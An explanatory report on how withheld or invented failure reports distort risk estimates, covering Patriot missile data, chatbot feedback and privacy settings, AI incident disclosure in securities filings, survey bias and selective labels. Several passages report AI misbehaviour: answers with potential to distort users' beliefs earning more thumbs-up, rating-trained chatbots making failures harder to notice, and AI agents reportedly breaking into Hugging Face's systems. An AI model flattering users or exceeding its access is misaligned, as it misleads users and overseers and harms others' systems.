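Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, calls this reasoning "negative proof". It may be reasonable in a city, where people would notice an exploding warhead, but some Scuds probably came down in the desert. The Army was in effect treating the absence of a report as a success, like the logging software in the running example.

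Even a thorough search would not have shown how many warheads the Patriot stopped. The House Committee on Government Operations points out that some Scuds also broke up and landed without exploding properly when nobody had fired a Patriot at them. If a crew had fired at one of these, the Army would have taken the dud warhead as evidence of a kill. Analysts also needed to know how many warheads would have failed on their own.

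Crews could collect better data by printing a Scud's radar track, which might show whether the missile slowed down or broke apart after an interception. To do so, they had to press a button at the right moment while under attack. Hildreth found such printouts for only about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9% of engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. Another 16% had weaker evidence, such as tracking data that showed a Patriot coming close to a Scud. Together these make up the 25% in which the Army had high confidence. Most of the other engagements left too little evidence to show whether the missile had worked, so 9% should not be read as the Patriot's success rate. GAO concluded that the data to determine the true rate did not exist.

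Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and the Patriot's best-known critic, also had a data problem. He studied television footage and argued that nearly all the Patriots had missed by a wide margin. But another analyst told the House committee that a Scud could travel 35 metres between two frames of video, so a hit could look like a miss. GAO's *Postal's Video Analysis* also concluded that the television videos were unreliable.

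### Why invented successes are harder to correct

Statistical methods for missing data usually assume that some cases are missing but the recorded ones are accurate. Unreported enemy contacts fit this assumption, but fake certificates, copied storyboards and mistaken "probable kills" do not.

In the running example, suppose a developer somehow knows the exact reporting rates for failures. Dividing the recorded failures by these rates gives 80 ÷ 0.5 = 160 failures on routine uses and 40 ÷ 0.1 = 400 on hard ones, so the developer recovers the true failure rate of 5.6%.

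Suppose headquarters also orders operators to try the system on another 2,000 hard uses. They have no time, so they file 2,000 copied reports of success. The same calculation still gives 400 failures on hard uses, but out of 4,000 apparent uses instead of 2,000. The estimated failure rate on hard uses is therefore 10%, half the true rate, and the overall estimate falls to 4.7%. Although the developer's reporting rates are exactly right, adjusting for them doesn't remove the fabricated successes.

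Invented reports can also hide that records are missing. A developer who knows that there were 10,000 uses but has only 9,560 records can tell that 440 are missing. If operators file 440 invented successes in their place, the total comes to 10,000, the apparent failure rate is 1.2%, and the developer cannot detect the problem from the count. An organisation that punishes gaps in its records, without requiring fewer reports or allowing time to write them, may therefore end up with data that look complete but are less accurate.

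The people who receive false reports often know that they are false. Army staff officers at the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras that they did not trust the compliance data, and one admitted to submitting inaccurate figures in an earlier job. Former battalion commanders suspected that many of the slides showing 100% compliance were wrong. The Army kept using such figures in briefings and answers to Congress.

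The manager responsible for the Patriot spreadsheet told Davis that its gaps and inconsistencies were no surprise, because it was meant to keep people informed during the war and nobody had checked it for analysis. The Patriot project office used it anyway, and Hildreth estimates that the Army filled gaps from it in perhaps more than 80% of cases. The manager knew how unreliable the entries were, but the spreadsheet did not record that, so anyone who trained a model on it would have had to ask the manager.

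## Which failures reach the developers of AI systems

A chatbot can record every word of a conversation automatically, so its developer does not have to wait for someone to write a report, as a hospital or an army often must. But users and their employers can often stop the developer from training on the record, and the record alone doesn't show whether an answer was right. To judge answers at scale, developers rely on ratings, follow-up messages, copied answers and complaints, all of which depend on what users notice and choose to do.

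### Rating buttons

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude let users give each answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, but few people do. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users rate answers. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, counted ratings in the logs of a coding assistant that Google's developers use. Over nine weeks, 372 developers sent the assistant about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the answers, or 0.6%.

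Most people seem to know that the feedback buttons exist. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of 526 users, 400 had rated an answer, but only 152 had added a written comment. Of the 78 people who explained why they had given no feedback, 27 did not know they could.

A rating records how the user felt about an answer at the time, and users are pleased with some failures at first. *Who's in Charge?* looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Those with a moderate or severe potential to do so received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it. If they had rated the draft when it appeared, they might well have given it a thumbs-up. Such failures reach the developer labelled as successes, which matters if the developer then trains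 on the ratings.

The mix of people who give ratings can also change. Among the conversations that users sent as feedback, the share with this potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell why. Claude's behaviour may have changed, or different people may have started to send feedback.

Users who rate an answer can also lose some privacy. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on an entire conversation if the user rates any answer in it, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic removes the link to the user's identity and then stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* states that if users have switched off the setting that lets Google train on their chats but then send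 feedback, Google also collects their last 24 hours of chats, which its staff or contractors may read.

Someone who reports bad advice about an illness with one click therefore also hands over what they said about the illness. Ratings probably underrepresent failures on private subjects as a result, although the policies don't show how many people choose not to report.

Employers can block ratings. According to Anthropic's page for business customers, also titled *Is my data used for model training?*, the owner of a Claude Team or Enterprise account can switch off the rating buttons for every member. Anthropic then receives neither positive nor negative ratings from those members.

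### Follow-up messages

Users often show by their next message that an answer was bad. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of each message that followed an answer. About 7% of all messages, or roughly 2,500, were negative, and 1% were positive. By comparison, there were 200 ratings, positive and negative combined. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and agreed with the model on 85% of the negative messages.

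Follow-up messages over-represent failures because dissatisfied users have to explain what needs fixing, while satisfied users can simply leave. But some dissatisfied users also leave without replying. In the Google study, a third of the conversations consisted of a single user message, so there was no follow-up to classify. Presumably some of these users got what they needed and others gave up, but the log looks the same in both cases.

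Developers who stopped using the assistant had written somewhat more negative messages beforehand, though the correlation was weak, at 0.15. If the tool drives away the people it fails most often, later logs will contain fewer failures even if the tool has not improved. Negative conversations were about ten messages long, compared with about four for neutral ones, so a count of complaints gives extra weight to users who stay and argue.

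A complaint is also weak evidence that the model was at fault. The user may have asked an unclear question, or the model may have refused a request that its developer wanted it to refuse. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines both possibilities and describes such feedback as a noisy signal for training. Nam and colleagues point out that a user may be happy with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, in which case there is no complaint to find.

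### Copied and edited answers

A programmer who deletes or rewrites a suggested line of code provides evidence of a failure without reporting it. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained its models on data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out. The data include suggestions that users accepted or modified. The programme does not cover Copilot's business customers.

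Bugs that the programmer overlooks count as successes in such data. Suppose a programmer accepts a faulty suggestion, discovers the bug a month later and reports it on the project's issue page. GitHub does not use the content of issues in this programme, so its training data would contain the acceptance but not the bug report. If the programmer asks Copilot to help fix the bug, GitHub may record that request too, but would still have to connect it to the original suggestion.

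GitHub reports that programmers accepted more suggestions after it trained its models on data from Microsoft employees. The suggestions may have improved, but a higher acceptance rate alone can't show that they contained fewer hidden bugs.

Acceptance is harder to define in a chat, where a user may read an answer and act on it without copying anything. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* proposes tracking readers' mouse movements instead and trains models to produce text that readers are likely to point at. This method captures reactions from people who would never press a feedback button, but readers can still linger over a passage without noticing that it is false.

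### Support tickets

Writing to a support team takes longer than pressing a button, so support tickets probably overrepresent failures that cost users money or stop their work. Tickets are also likely to contain more detail than a thumbs-down. But OpenAI's policy is to use support conversations to improve its models only if the user has left training switched on. If the user has opted out, support staff can still act on a careful account of a failure, but OpenAI does not train on it. OpenAI could have trained on the whole conversation if the same user had pressed the thumbs-down button.

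Employees may complain to their own company's IT department instead. The developer then hears of the failure only if that department passes it on.

### Conversation logs

Logs could fill many of these gaps, because they include conversations in which the user neither rated a response nor complained. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some offered no way to opt out.

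The current rules of three of these companies appear below. The entries for OpenAI come from its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

| Company | Does it train on personal chats? | On temporary or incognito chats? | On business data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user turns this off | No | Not by default, including API data |
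| Anthropic | Yes, if the user allows it | No | Not by default, including API data |
| Google | Yes, if the "Keep activity" setting is on | No | Work and school accounts may have different terms |

These settings do not cover every conversation. Anthropic may use chats that it has flagged for safety review to train the models that enforce its usage policy. OpenAI may use what people type in its programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, even if they have switched training off. Developers can therefore still learn from opted-out users' conversations when they look dangerous, but not when they contain an ordinary wrong answer about tax or grammar.

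Excluding business data could hide far more failures than individual opt-outs do. In the running example, suppose that all 2,000 hard uses were on business accounts and all 8,000 routine ones were on personal accounts. Suppose also that the developer sees every personal conversation and recognises every failure in it. The developer would find 160 failures in 8,000 uses, a rate of 2%, while the true rate across all uses is 5.6%.

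In this example, business successes are missing as well as business failures, so nobody is hiding failures because they are failures. The developer could learn from billing records that there were 2,000 business uses, but to adjust its estimate for them it would need at least some business records with known outcomes, and here it has none. Some real business customers choose to share data, but they may differ from those that don't. The policies also don't show whether business uses fail more often than personal ones.

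People usually open a temporary chat before they know how good the answers will be, so their choice depends more on the topic than on the result. If embarrassing questions also get worse answers, the remaining logs will make the system look better than it is. OpenAI lets users save a temporary chat afterwards, which turns it into a regular chat that OpenAI can train on if the user's settings allow. If people mostly save the conversations that went well, the saved chats will add more successes than failures to the data.

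### Who opts out and who redacts

Few chatbot users seem to know that they can refuse to let companies train models on their data. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week. When asked in June and July 2024 whether users could opt out of training, 76.5% were not sure and only 14.1% knew that they could. More than half did not know that companies could use their data to improve a model.

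If those answers were accurate, at most about one in seven of these users could have deliberately opted out. This ignorance makes the developer's logs more complete. A publicity campaign about privacy settings could therefore change which conversations the developer sees, and so change the measured failure rate even if the model stayed the same.

Users can also share a conversation with parts removed. Grosse and Ebert asked how often people redact sensitive information, for example by changing names.

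| | At work (601 people) | In leisure time (763 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Enter nothing sensitive | 28.8% | 36.7% |
| Always redact | 22.3% | 13.0% |
| Sometimes redact | 20.0% | 12.8% |
| Rarely redact | 10.2% | 11.7% |
| Never redact | 18.8% | 25.8% |

These are self-reports, and some users may not recognise what is sensitive. Still, about half of the users at work reported redacting at least occasionally. Redaction can make a failure hard to diagnose even when the log reaches the developer. For example, a nurse might remove a patient's age from a question about a drug and receive an adult dose for a child. The logged answer looks reasonable for the logged question. If the nurse complains, an analyst may not be able to tell whether the model made a mistake or lacked a fact it needed.

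The survey covered habits but not the quality of the answers, so it can't show whether the conversations people withhold contain more or fewer failures than the ones they share. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the failure rates in both groups, for example by paying a random sample of users to let an independent reviewer read their shared and unshared conversations.

An employee's choice of account also determines who can learn of a failure. By default, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on conversations in a company's account, though the company may keep its own records. If an employee uses a personal account for work without telling anyone, the developer may be able to train on the conversation, while the employer has no record that AI was used. An employer who counts AI mistakes only in the company account would miss these cases, and employees who broke a rule by using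 AI have a reason not to report them.

### Incidents in companies' securities filings

Companies in turn decide what to tell outsiders about the failures they know of. Cruise, for example, left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its crash reports. Its owner, General Motors, also had to file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, because General Motors shares trade on a US exchange.

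Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked how often AI incidents appear in such filings. They began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports, which contained 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026. They could link 307 of these to one of 21 companies listed in the US. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months. (A current report announces a major event between the regular reports.)

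| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a resulting lawsuit, investigation or similar consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The researchers re-examined the three cases in the second row and moved one to the first, which would make the count five. Most of the general language was only loosely relevant. In 84 of the 278 cases, the language covered both the technology and the type of harm involved, and in the rest it covered only one of the two.

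Companies identified four of the incidents in their filings, most of which had become expensive or reached the courts. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors identified two incidents, one of which involved a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise after it suspended its driverless operations. The fourth was a lawsuit against Meta. The filings did not specifically describe any of the 57 incidents in which generative AI had produced an error, or mention any legal consequence of them.

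The 1.3% measures something different from the hospital reporting rates, because hospital incident systems exist for staff to record harm, whereas securities filings exist to inform investors. Companies must generally disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a chatbot's false answer may not affect the finances of a company as large as Alphabet. No general US rule required companies to report AI incidents during the period. Chincholikar and Chawla also did not search press releases, earnings calls or regulators' announcements, so a company could have given a safety regulator a full account of an incident and still appear in the bottom row of the table.

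Companies also did not necessarily keep these incidents secret, since all of them were already public. The study does not include failures that never reached the media or 243 incidents involving private companies. Chincholikar and Chawla therefore make no claim about the share of all corporate AI failures that investors hear about.

The study shows that securities filings would be a very poor source for a dataset of AI failures. They would omit almost all the incidents that journalists had already found, and most of the incidents they included would involve a large cost or a lawsuit. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents in the study, but even without the five companies that had the most incidents, the filings still contained no mention of the incident or any legal consequence in 92.5% of cases. The researchers also read all the relevant filings for 40 of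 the apparently undisclosed incidents and found nothing that their searches had missed.

Severe incidents may be more likely to appear in filings, but the cases are too few to tell. Filings covered 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 with limited harm, counting legal consequences. The study would probably not have detected a difference unless filings had covered around 13% of the severe incidents.

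UK-listed companies also write much more about AI risks than about actual harm. Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 of these companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only seven reports in the whole collection disclosed any harm from AI. Jaworski did not compare the reports with a separate list of incidents, so the low number could mean that companies left harm out of their reports, that little serious harm occurred, or both.

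Rules written for AI incidents also leave gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes how AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

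## How missing failures distort risk estimates and predictors

Hospitals, military units and AI companies all record some kinds of failure more often than others. Risk estimates based on these records will be wrong, and a short calculation shows by how much.

### How reporting rates change the odds

Take uses of a single kind, such as the hard uses in the running example. Let p be the share of them that fail, r₁ the probability that a failure enters the records, and r₀ the probability that a success does. Out of N uses, the records will contain on average N × p × r₁ failures and N × (1 − p) × r₀ successes. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds formula from the first section:

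recorded odds = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [r₁ ÷ r₀].

The first bracket is the true odds of failure, and the second is the ratio of the reporting rates. The reported odds still equal the true odds if an operator loses 99% of both its success and failure records, but they are half the true odds if it loses half of its failure records and nothing else.

In the running example operators record every success, so the ratio is simply the reporting rate for failures.

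| | Routine uses | Hard uses | Hard ÷ routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| True odds of failure | 0.0204 | 0.25 | 12.25 |
| Ratio of reporting rates | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Odds in the records | 0.0102 | 0.025 | 2.45 |
| True failure rate | 2% | 20% | 10 |
| Failure rate in the records | 1.0% | 2.4% | 2.4 |

Suppose the developer wants a person to check every case with a predicted failure risk above 5%. Hard uses fail 20% of the time, so they need that check. But a model trained on the records predicts a risk of 2.4% for them, so no one checks them, and all 400 failures go uncaught.

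The distortion is slightly worse if the missing failures stay in the file as successes. The recorded failure rate is then the true rate times the reporting rate, or 1% for routine uses and 2% for hard ones. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies this problem in medicine, where developers often count untested patients as healthy. Doctors test women too rarely for heart disease, so a model trained on such labels may recommend tests for women less often than for men.

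### When the ranking of risks survives

Many risk models use logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds. The model starts from a baseline, called the intercept, and adds or subtracts an amount for each feature of the case. Taking logarithms turns the formula above into a sum:

log(recorded odds) = log(true odds) + log(r₁ ÷ r₀).

If the ratio of reporting rates is the same for every kind of use, the last term is a constant and shifts only the intercept. The other coefficients and the ranking of cases are then correct, apart from random error. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression* (Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter, 2015) sets out this result for medical studies with incomplete records. Epidemiologists rely on it in case-control studies, which select people according to whether they have a disease.

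For example, suppose operators recorded 20% of the failures on both routine and hard uses. The recorded failure rates would be 0.4% and 4.8%, and the odds of failure would still be 12.25 times as high for hard uses. A developer with time to inspect only a few cases could use this model to choose the riskiest. But hard uses would fall just below the 5% threshold. The developer could fix that by lowering the threshold to about 1%, but would need the reporting rates to calculate that number.

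If the ratio varies, the ranking can change too. Suppose the original example included a third kind of use that fails 5% of the time, and operators reported 50% of those failures, as they do for routine uses. Its failure rate in the records would be 2.6%, above the 2.4% for hard uses, although hard uses are four times as risky. Hard uses would even appear safer than routine ones if operators reported only 4% of the failures on hard uses, because the records would then contain 16 failures in 1,616 hard uses, or 0.99%, against 1.01% for routine uses.

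Losing more data can sometimes correct the comparison. Suppose a fault also deleted 80% of the successes on hard uses. The ratio of reporting rates for hard uses would be 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5, the same as for routine uses, and the odds in the records would again differ by a factor of 12.25. According to Bartlett and colleagues, the coefficients are correct whenever the probability of being recorded is the product of one number that depends only on the features and another that depends only on the outcome. An analyst therefore can't judge the bias from the number of missing records alone.

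This protection has limits. According to a table in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*, linear regression, which a developer might use to predict the cost of a failure, generally gives biased coefficients when missingness depends on the outcome. Logistic regression can also give biased coefficients if the analyst has reduced a continuous outcome to yes or no. In *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome*, Cornish, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) found a generally small bias when the chance of a complete record depended on both the original measurement and the feature under study. Failure reports could have this problem if operators decide what to report based on severity, while the developer's file contains only "failed" or "worked".

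### Why more records do not help

A large collection of records usually doesn't make up for the missing ones. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an identity that shows why.

As before, let Y be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, let R be 1 if the case is in the records and 0 if it is not, and let f be the share of all cases recorded. The failure rate in the records is the average of R × Y over all uses, divided by f. Subtracting the true failure rate leaves the covariance of R and Y, divided by f. A covariance equals a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). The error is therefore

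error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between being recorded and failing, and σ is the standard deviation of Y.

In the running example, f is 0.956 because 9,560 of the 10,000 uses are in the records. The correlation is −0.88, the square root is 0.21 and the standard deviation is 0.23. Their product is −0.043, which equals the recorded rate of 1.3% minus the true rate of 5.6%. The identity holds exactly whenever the recorded values are correct, so it covers withheld failures but not invented successes such as the Army's copied storyboards.

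The number of records affects the error only through f, the share recorded. If people used the system a million times and operators kept the same recording habits, the developer would have 956,000 records and the same error. The usual 95% confidence interval, which allows only for random variation, would narrow from 1.0–1.5% to 1.23–1.28%. Meng calls this growing confidence in a wrong estimate the Big Data Paradox.

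Meng also works out how large a random sample would have to be to have the same typical error. For large populations this effective sample size is approximately

[f ÷ (1 − f)] × [1 ÷ ρ²].

In the running example, the 9,560 records are about as accurate as a random sample of 28 uses (21.7 ÷ 0.776). Such a sample would contain one or two failures on average, and few developers would trust a failure rate based on that. A random check of 100 uses would typically be wrong by 2.3 percentage points, about half the error of the records.

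Even a much smaller correlation than the one in this example can make an estimate far less accurate. Using a large survey from the 2016 US election, Meng estimated the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support at about −0.005. With that correlation, an estimate from the answers of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400. The analyst can't estimate the correlation from the records alone, because every case in them has R = 1.

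Nearly complete records can still understate the risk of rare failures. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) points out that a 99% sample of a population gives almost no error, even if the sampling was somewhat biased. But when failures are rare, a small error in percentage points can be most of the failure rate. If a system fails 1% of the time, a 99% sample could omit every failure.

More detailed records can also make predictions worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, study models that predict crime from arrests. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because the police there catch a larger share. Yet a model that includes neighbourhood will give that person a higher risk score, since another arrest is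 more likely there. In the paper's simulations, adding neighbourhood always improved predictions of arrests but sometimes worsened predictions of offences.

Suppose a system fails equally often at two equally busy sites, but staff at the first report every failure and staff at the second report only half, with the unreported failures counted as successes. A model that includes site as a predictor will estimate the first site's risk correctly and the second's at half its true value. A model without site will estimate both risks a quarter too low. The model without site fits the records less well, but the average squared error in its risk estimates is half as large.

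### The vaccine surveys of 2021

In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of error by comparing three online surveys with independent CDC figures on how many US adults had received a first vaccine dose.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
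| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its confidence intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10.

Part of the error came from who answered the surveys. Even after adjustment, only 21% of the Facebook survey's respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of US adults, and people in this group were less likely to be vaccinated. But the Census survey adjusted for education and race and still overestimated uptake by more than ten percentage points in late May, so its respondents must have differed from other people in ways these adjustments missed.

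Comparisons between states were unreliable too. In March, the large surveys' rankings of states by vaccination rate barely agreed with the CDC's (rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement). By May the correlations had risen to 0.78 and 0.74, even though the error in the national figure had grown.

An analyst also could not assume that the error would stay constant and cancel out of a trend. The errors were only a few points in January and grew later, so both large surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was spreading. Bradley and colleagues point out that this could happen even if people's willingness to answer surveys never changed. Early in 2021 vaccination depended mostly on eligibility, but later it depended more on personal choice, which may be more closely related to answering surveys. Similarly, a developer may see a false trend in failures because the mix of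 failures has changed, even if operators still report the same share of each kind.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the study, argues that the correlation in Meng's identity does not account for survey errors other than sampling bias and cannot show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. Bradley and colleagues calculated the correlation from the total error, so it may reflect misunderstood questions as well as unrepresentative respondents, but the total error is 17 points whatever its causes.

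Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC's figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys in Germany with a benchmark for vaccination. It found that 29 differed from the benchmark by more than chance would explain, and 24 of those were above it. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* again found that the larger of two surveys, this time in India, was less accurate. The larger survey had about 25,000 responses and an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for the smaller one, which had about 2,700 responses.

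### Why a test set hides the problem

Developers usually check a model on a test set of cases they did not use to train it. If those cases come from the same reports as the training data, the withheld failures are missing from them too. In the running example, a model trained on half of the records would predict failure rates of about 1.0% for routine uses and 2.4% for hard ones, and the rates in the other half would match. Over the next 10,000 uses, the model would predict about 130 failures, but about 560 would occur.

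A correct model would do badly on this test. It would predict failure rates of 2% and 20%, or about 486 failures among the 9,560 records, which contain only 120. A developer choosing between the two models would reject the correct one because it would appear to overestimate the risk fourfold.

Some performance measures are less sensitive to missing failures. One is the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. Corbin and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases with a model whose risk estimates were exactly right, then hid half of the positive outcomes. The AUROC stayed at 0.84, but the share of the model's positive predictions that were correct appeared to fall from 75% to 61%, and the model appeared to overestimate risk. They note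 that a model fitted to the remaining data would appear well calibrated while underestimating risk.

The AUROC is reliable here only because every positive case was equally likely to go missing. In the running example, a model that ranks hard uses above routine ones has a true AUROC of 0.77 but scores only 0.58 on the records, because most of the failures it ranks correctly are missing from them. Testing on these records also makes the model's risk estimates look better than they are.

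### Selective labels

Selective labels, such as the results of laboratory tests that doctors skip, also occur outside medicine. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained on these cases estimates the risk among defendants whom judges released, rather than among all defendants.

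Selective labels differ from self-censoring because a judge or doctor decides without knowing the outcome, so the outcome can't cause its own absence. If the decision depends only on recorded information, the outcomes are missing at random, and the rates among cases with the same records are correct. But a doctor may order a test because a patient looks pale or describes an alarming pain, and neither is recorded in the dataset. Ill patients are then more likely to be tested than healthy patients with identical records. The outcomes are missing not at random, and the odds formula for hidden failures also applies here, with r₁ and r₀ as the probabilities of testing ill and healthy patients.

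Hidden failures often cause the opposite error from selective medical testing. Doctors look for disease, so the patients they test are sicker than the rest, whereas operators who hide failures make a system look safer. A hospital could fill in missing results by testing more patients, but a hidden failure is already known to the operator, so the developer needs the operator's cooperation or another source to learn about it.

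Some outcomes may never be available. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that in New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so a model trained on released defendants can only extrapolate to such cases. They also studied calls to a child-abuse hotline, where the outcome was known only if staff decided to investigate. In a partly simulated version of the data, a model trained on investigated calls did not generalise to calls that staff had confidently and correctly dismissed, and testing it on investigated calls did not reveal this.

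Theoretical guarantees can fail for the same reason. *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback* (2024) shows that standard bounds on a model's error on new cases are wrong when outcomes appear only after a favourable decision, such as approving a loan. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the difficulty of evaluating a system that would replace or assist human decision-makers when the data come from the decisions it is meant to improve.

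A model can also cause its own labels to go missing, as when doctors follow its advice to skip a test with a predictable result. Corbin and colleagues trained three models on Stanford hospital records to predict the results of common blood tests, using 40,000 past tests for each model. They then removed the results of the tests that the models' advice would have prevented. The remaining tests were mostly ones whose results were hard to predict, so the AUROC on them was up to 20% below its true value. A hospital might mistake such a drop for a decline in the model's performance and abandon a useful tool.

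Here the outcomes were missing at random, because whether they were missing depended only on the models' predictions and chance. In the paper's simulations, this kind of selection left calibration intact but changed the AUROC. It fell from 0.84 to 0.68 when difficult cases were more likely to remain, and rose to 0.91 when easy cases were. When the selection depended on the outcomes themselves, calibration changed but the AUROC did not. A developer therefore needs to know why outcomes are missing before deciding which measure to trust.

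### Heart patients whom doctors did not test

Selective labels can even make a model rank patients in the wrong order. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) demonstrate this with models that use electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in the heart's blood supply. Confirming the syndrome usually requires catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart's arteries, and only selected patients have this procedure. Some forms of the syndrome are clear on an ECG, but others can occur even when the ECG is normal.

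In an invented example, 10% of patients have a form of the disease that does not affect the ECG. Among patients with a normal ECG, doctors catheterise 90% of those with this form, because of their symptoms, and 5% of those without it. This 18-fold difference turns true odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 2 to 1 among catheterised patients, so two thirds of them have this form. Only about 1% of the patients with a normal ECG who were not catheterised have it. If doctors catheterise 90% of all patients with an abnormal ECG, the share among those catheterised is still 10%. A model trained only on catheterised patients would therefore learn that a normal ECG is a sign of this form of the disease.

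Schubert and colleagues trained three existing ECG models on catheterised emergency patients at a US hospital to predict which of them would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. The catheterised group had 2,157 patients, including those used for testing. The researchers then applied the models to 42,671 patients who had neither a catheterisation nor a stress test. Since nobody had checked these patients' arteries, the researchers looked at whether they had a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack, or died within 30 days.

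The three models had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.77 among catheterised patients, but between 0.38 and 0.48 for 30-day events among untested patients. A score below 0.5 means patients with higher predicted risk tended to have fewer events. A hospital that evaluated the models only on catheterised patients would have approved all three.

To find out whether the type of disease mattered, the researchers trained more models on a dataset from a hospital in Chongqing, China, in which every patient's arteries had been examined. They applied these models to the same untested US patients.

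| Condition the model learned to predict | AUROC for 30-day events |
|---|---|
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.71 |
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.69 |
| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.68 |
| All acute coronary syndrome | 0.52 |
| Unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG | 0.31 |

In the unstable angina model, 34.3% of patients in the lowest-scoring tenth had an event, compared with 5.7% in the highest-scoring tenth. The model for the whole syndrome was almost useless, apparently because it combined valid signs of a heart attack with the misleading pattern from unstable angina.

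The researchers' simulations support this explanation. The ranking reversed only when doctors tested selectively and some of the disease was invisible to the model. Weighting the tested patients by their chance of being tested, as estimated from the ECG alone, left the AUROC at 0.38. It rose to 0.64 only when the weights also used the symptoms that had guided the doctors.

The evidence from real patients is less conclusive. A major cardiac event can happen for reasons other than a missed coronary syndrome, and the main comparison uses different outcomes for tested and untested patients. The unstable angina model had an AUROC of 0.40 for 30-day events among catheterised US patients, so part of its reversal may have a simpler cause. In Chongqing, the model had to distinguish unstable angina from heart attacks as well as from healthy hearts, so it may have learned to give low scores to patients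 whose ECGs showed signs of a heart attack.

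## How missing failures distort models trained on user ratings

A risk model trained on incomplete records learns the wrong risks. A chatbot trained on user ratings can also make the records less complete, because what it tells users affects whether they notice its failures. In the running example, operators recorded 120 of 560 failures. If the number of recorded failures fell after training, the model might be failing less often, or its failures might have become harder to spot.

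### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic procedure, called reinforcement learning. The developer has the model write responses to a prompt, scores each response using one or more reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The developer repeats this with many prompts.

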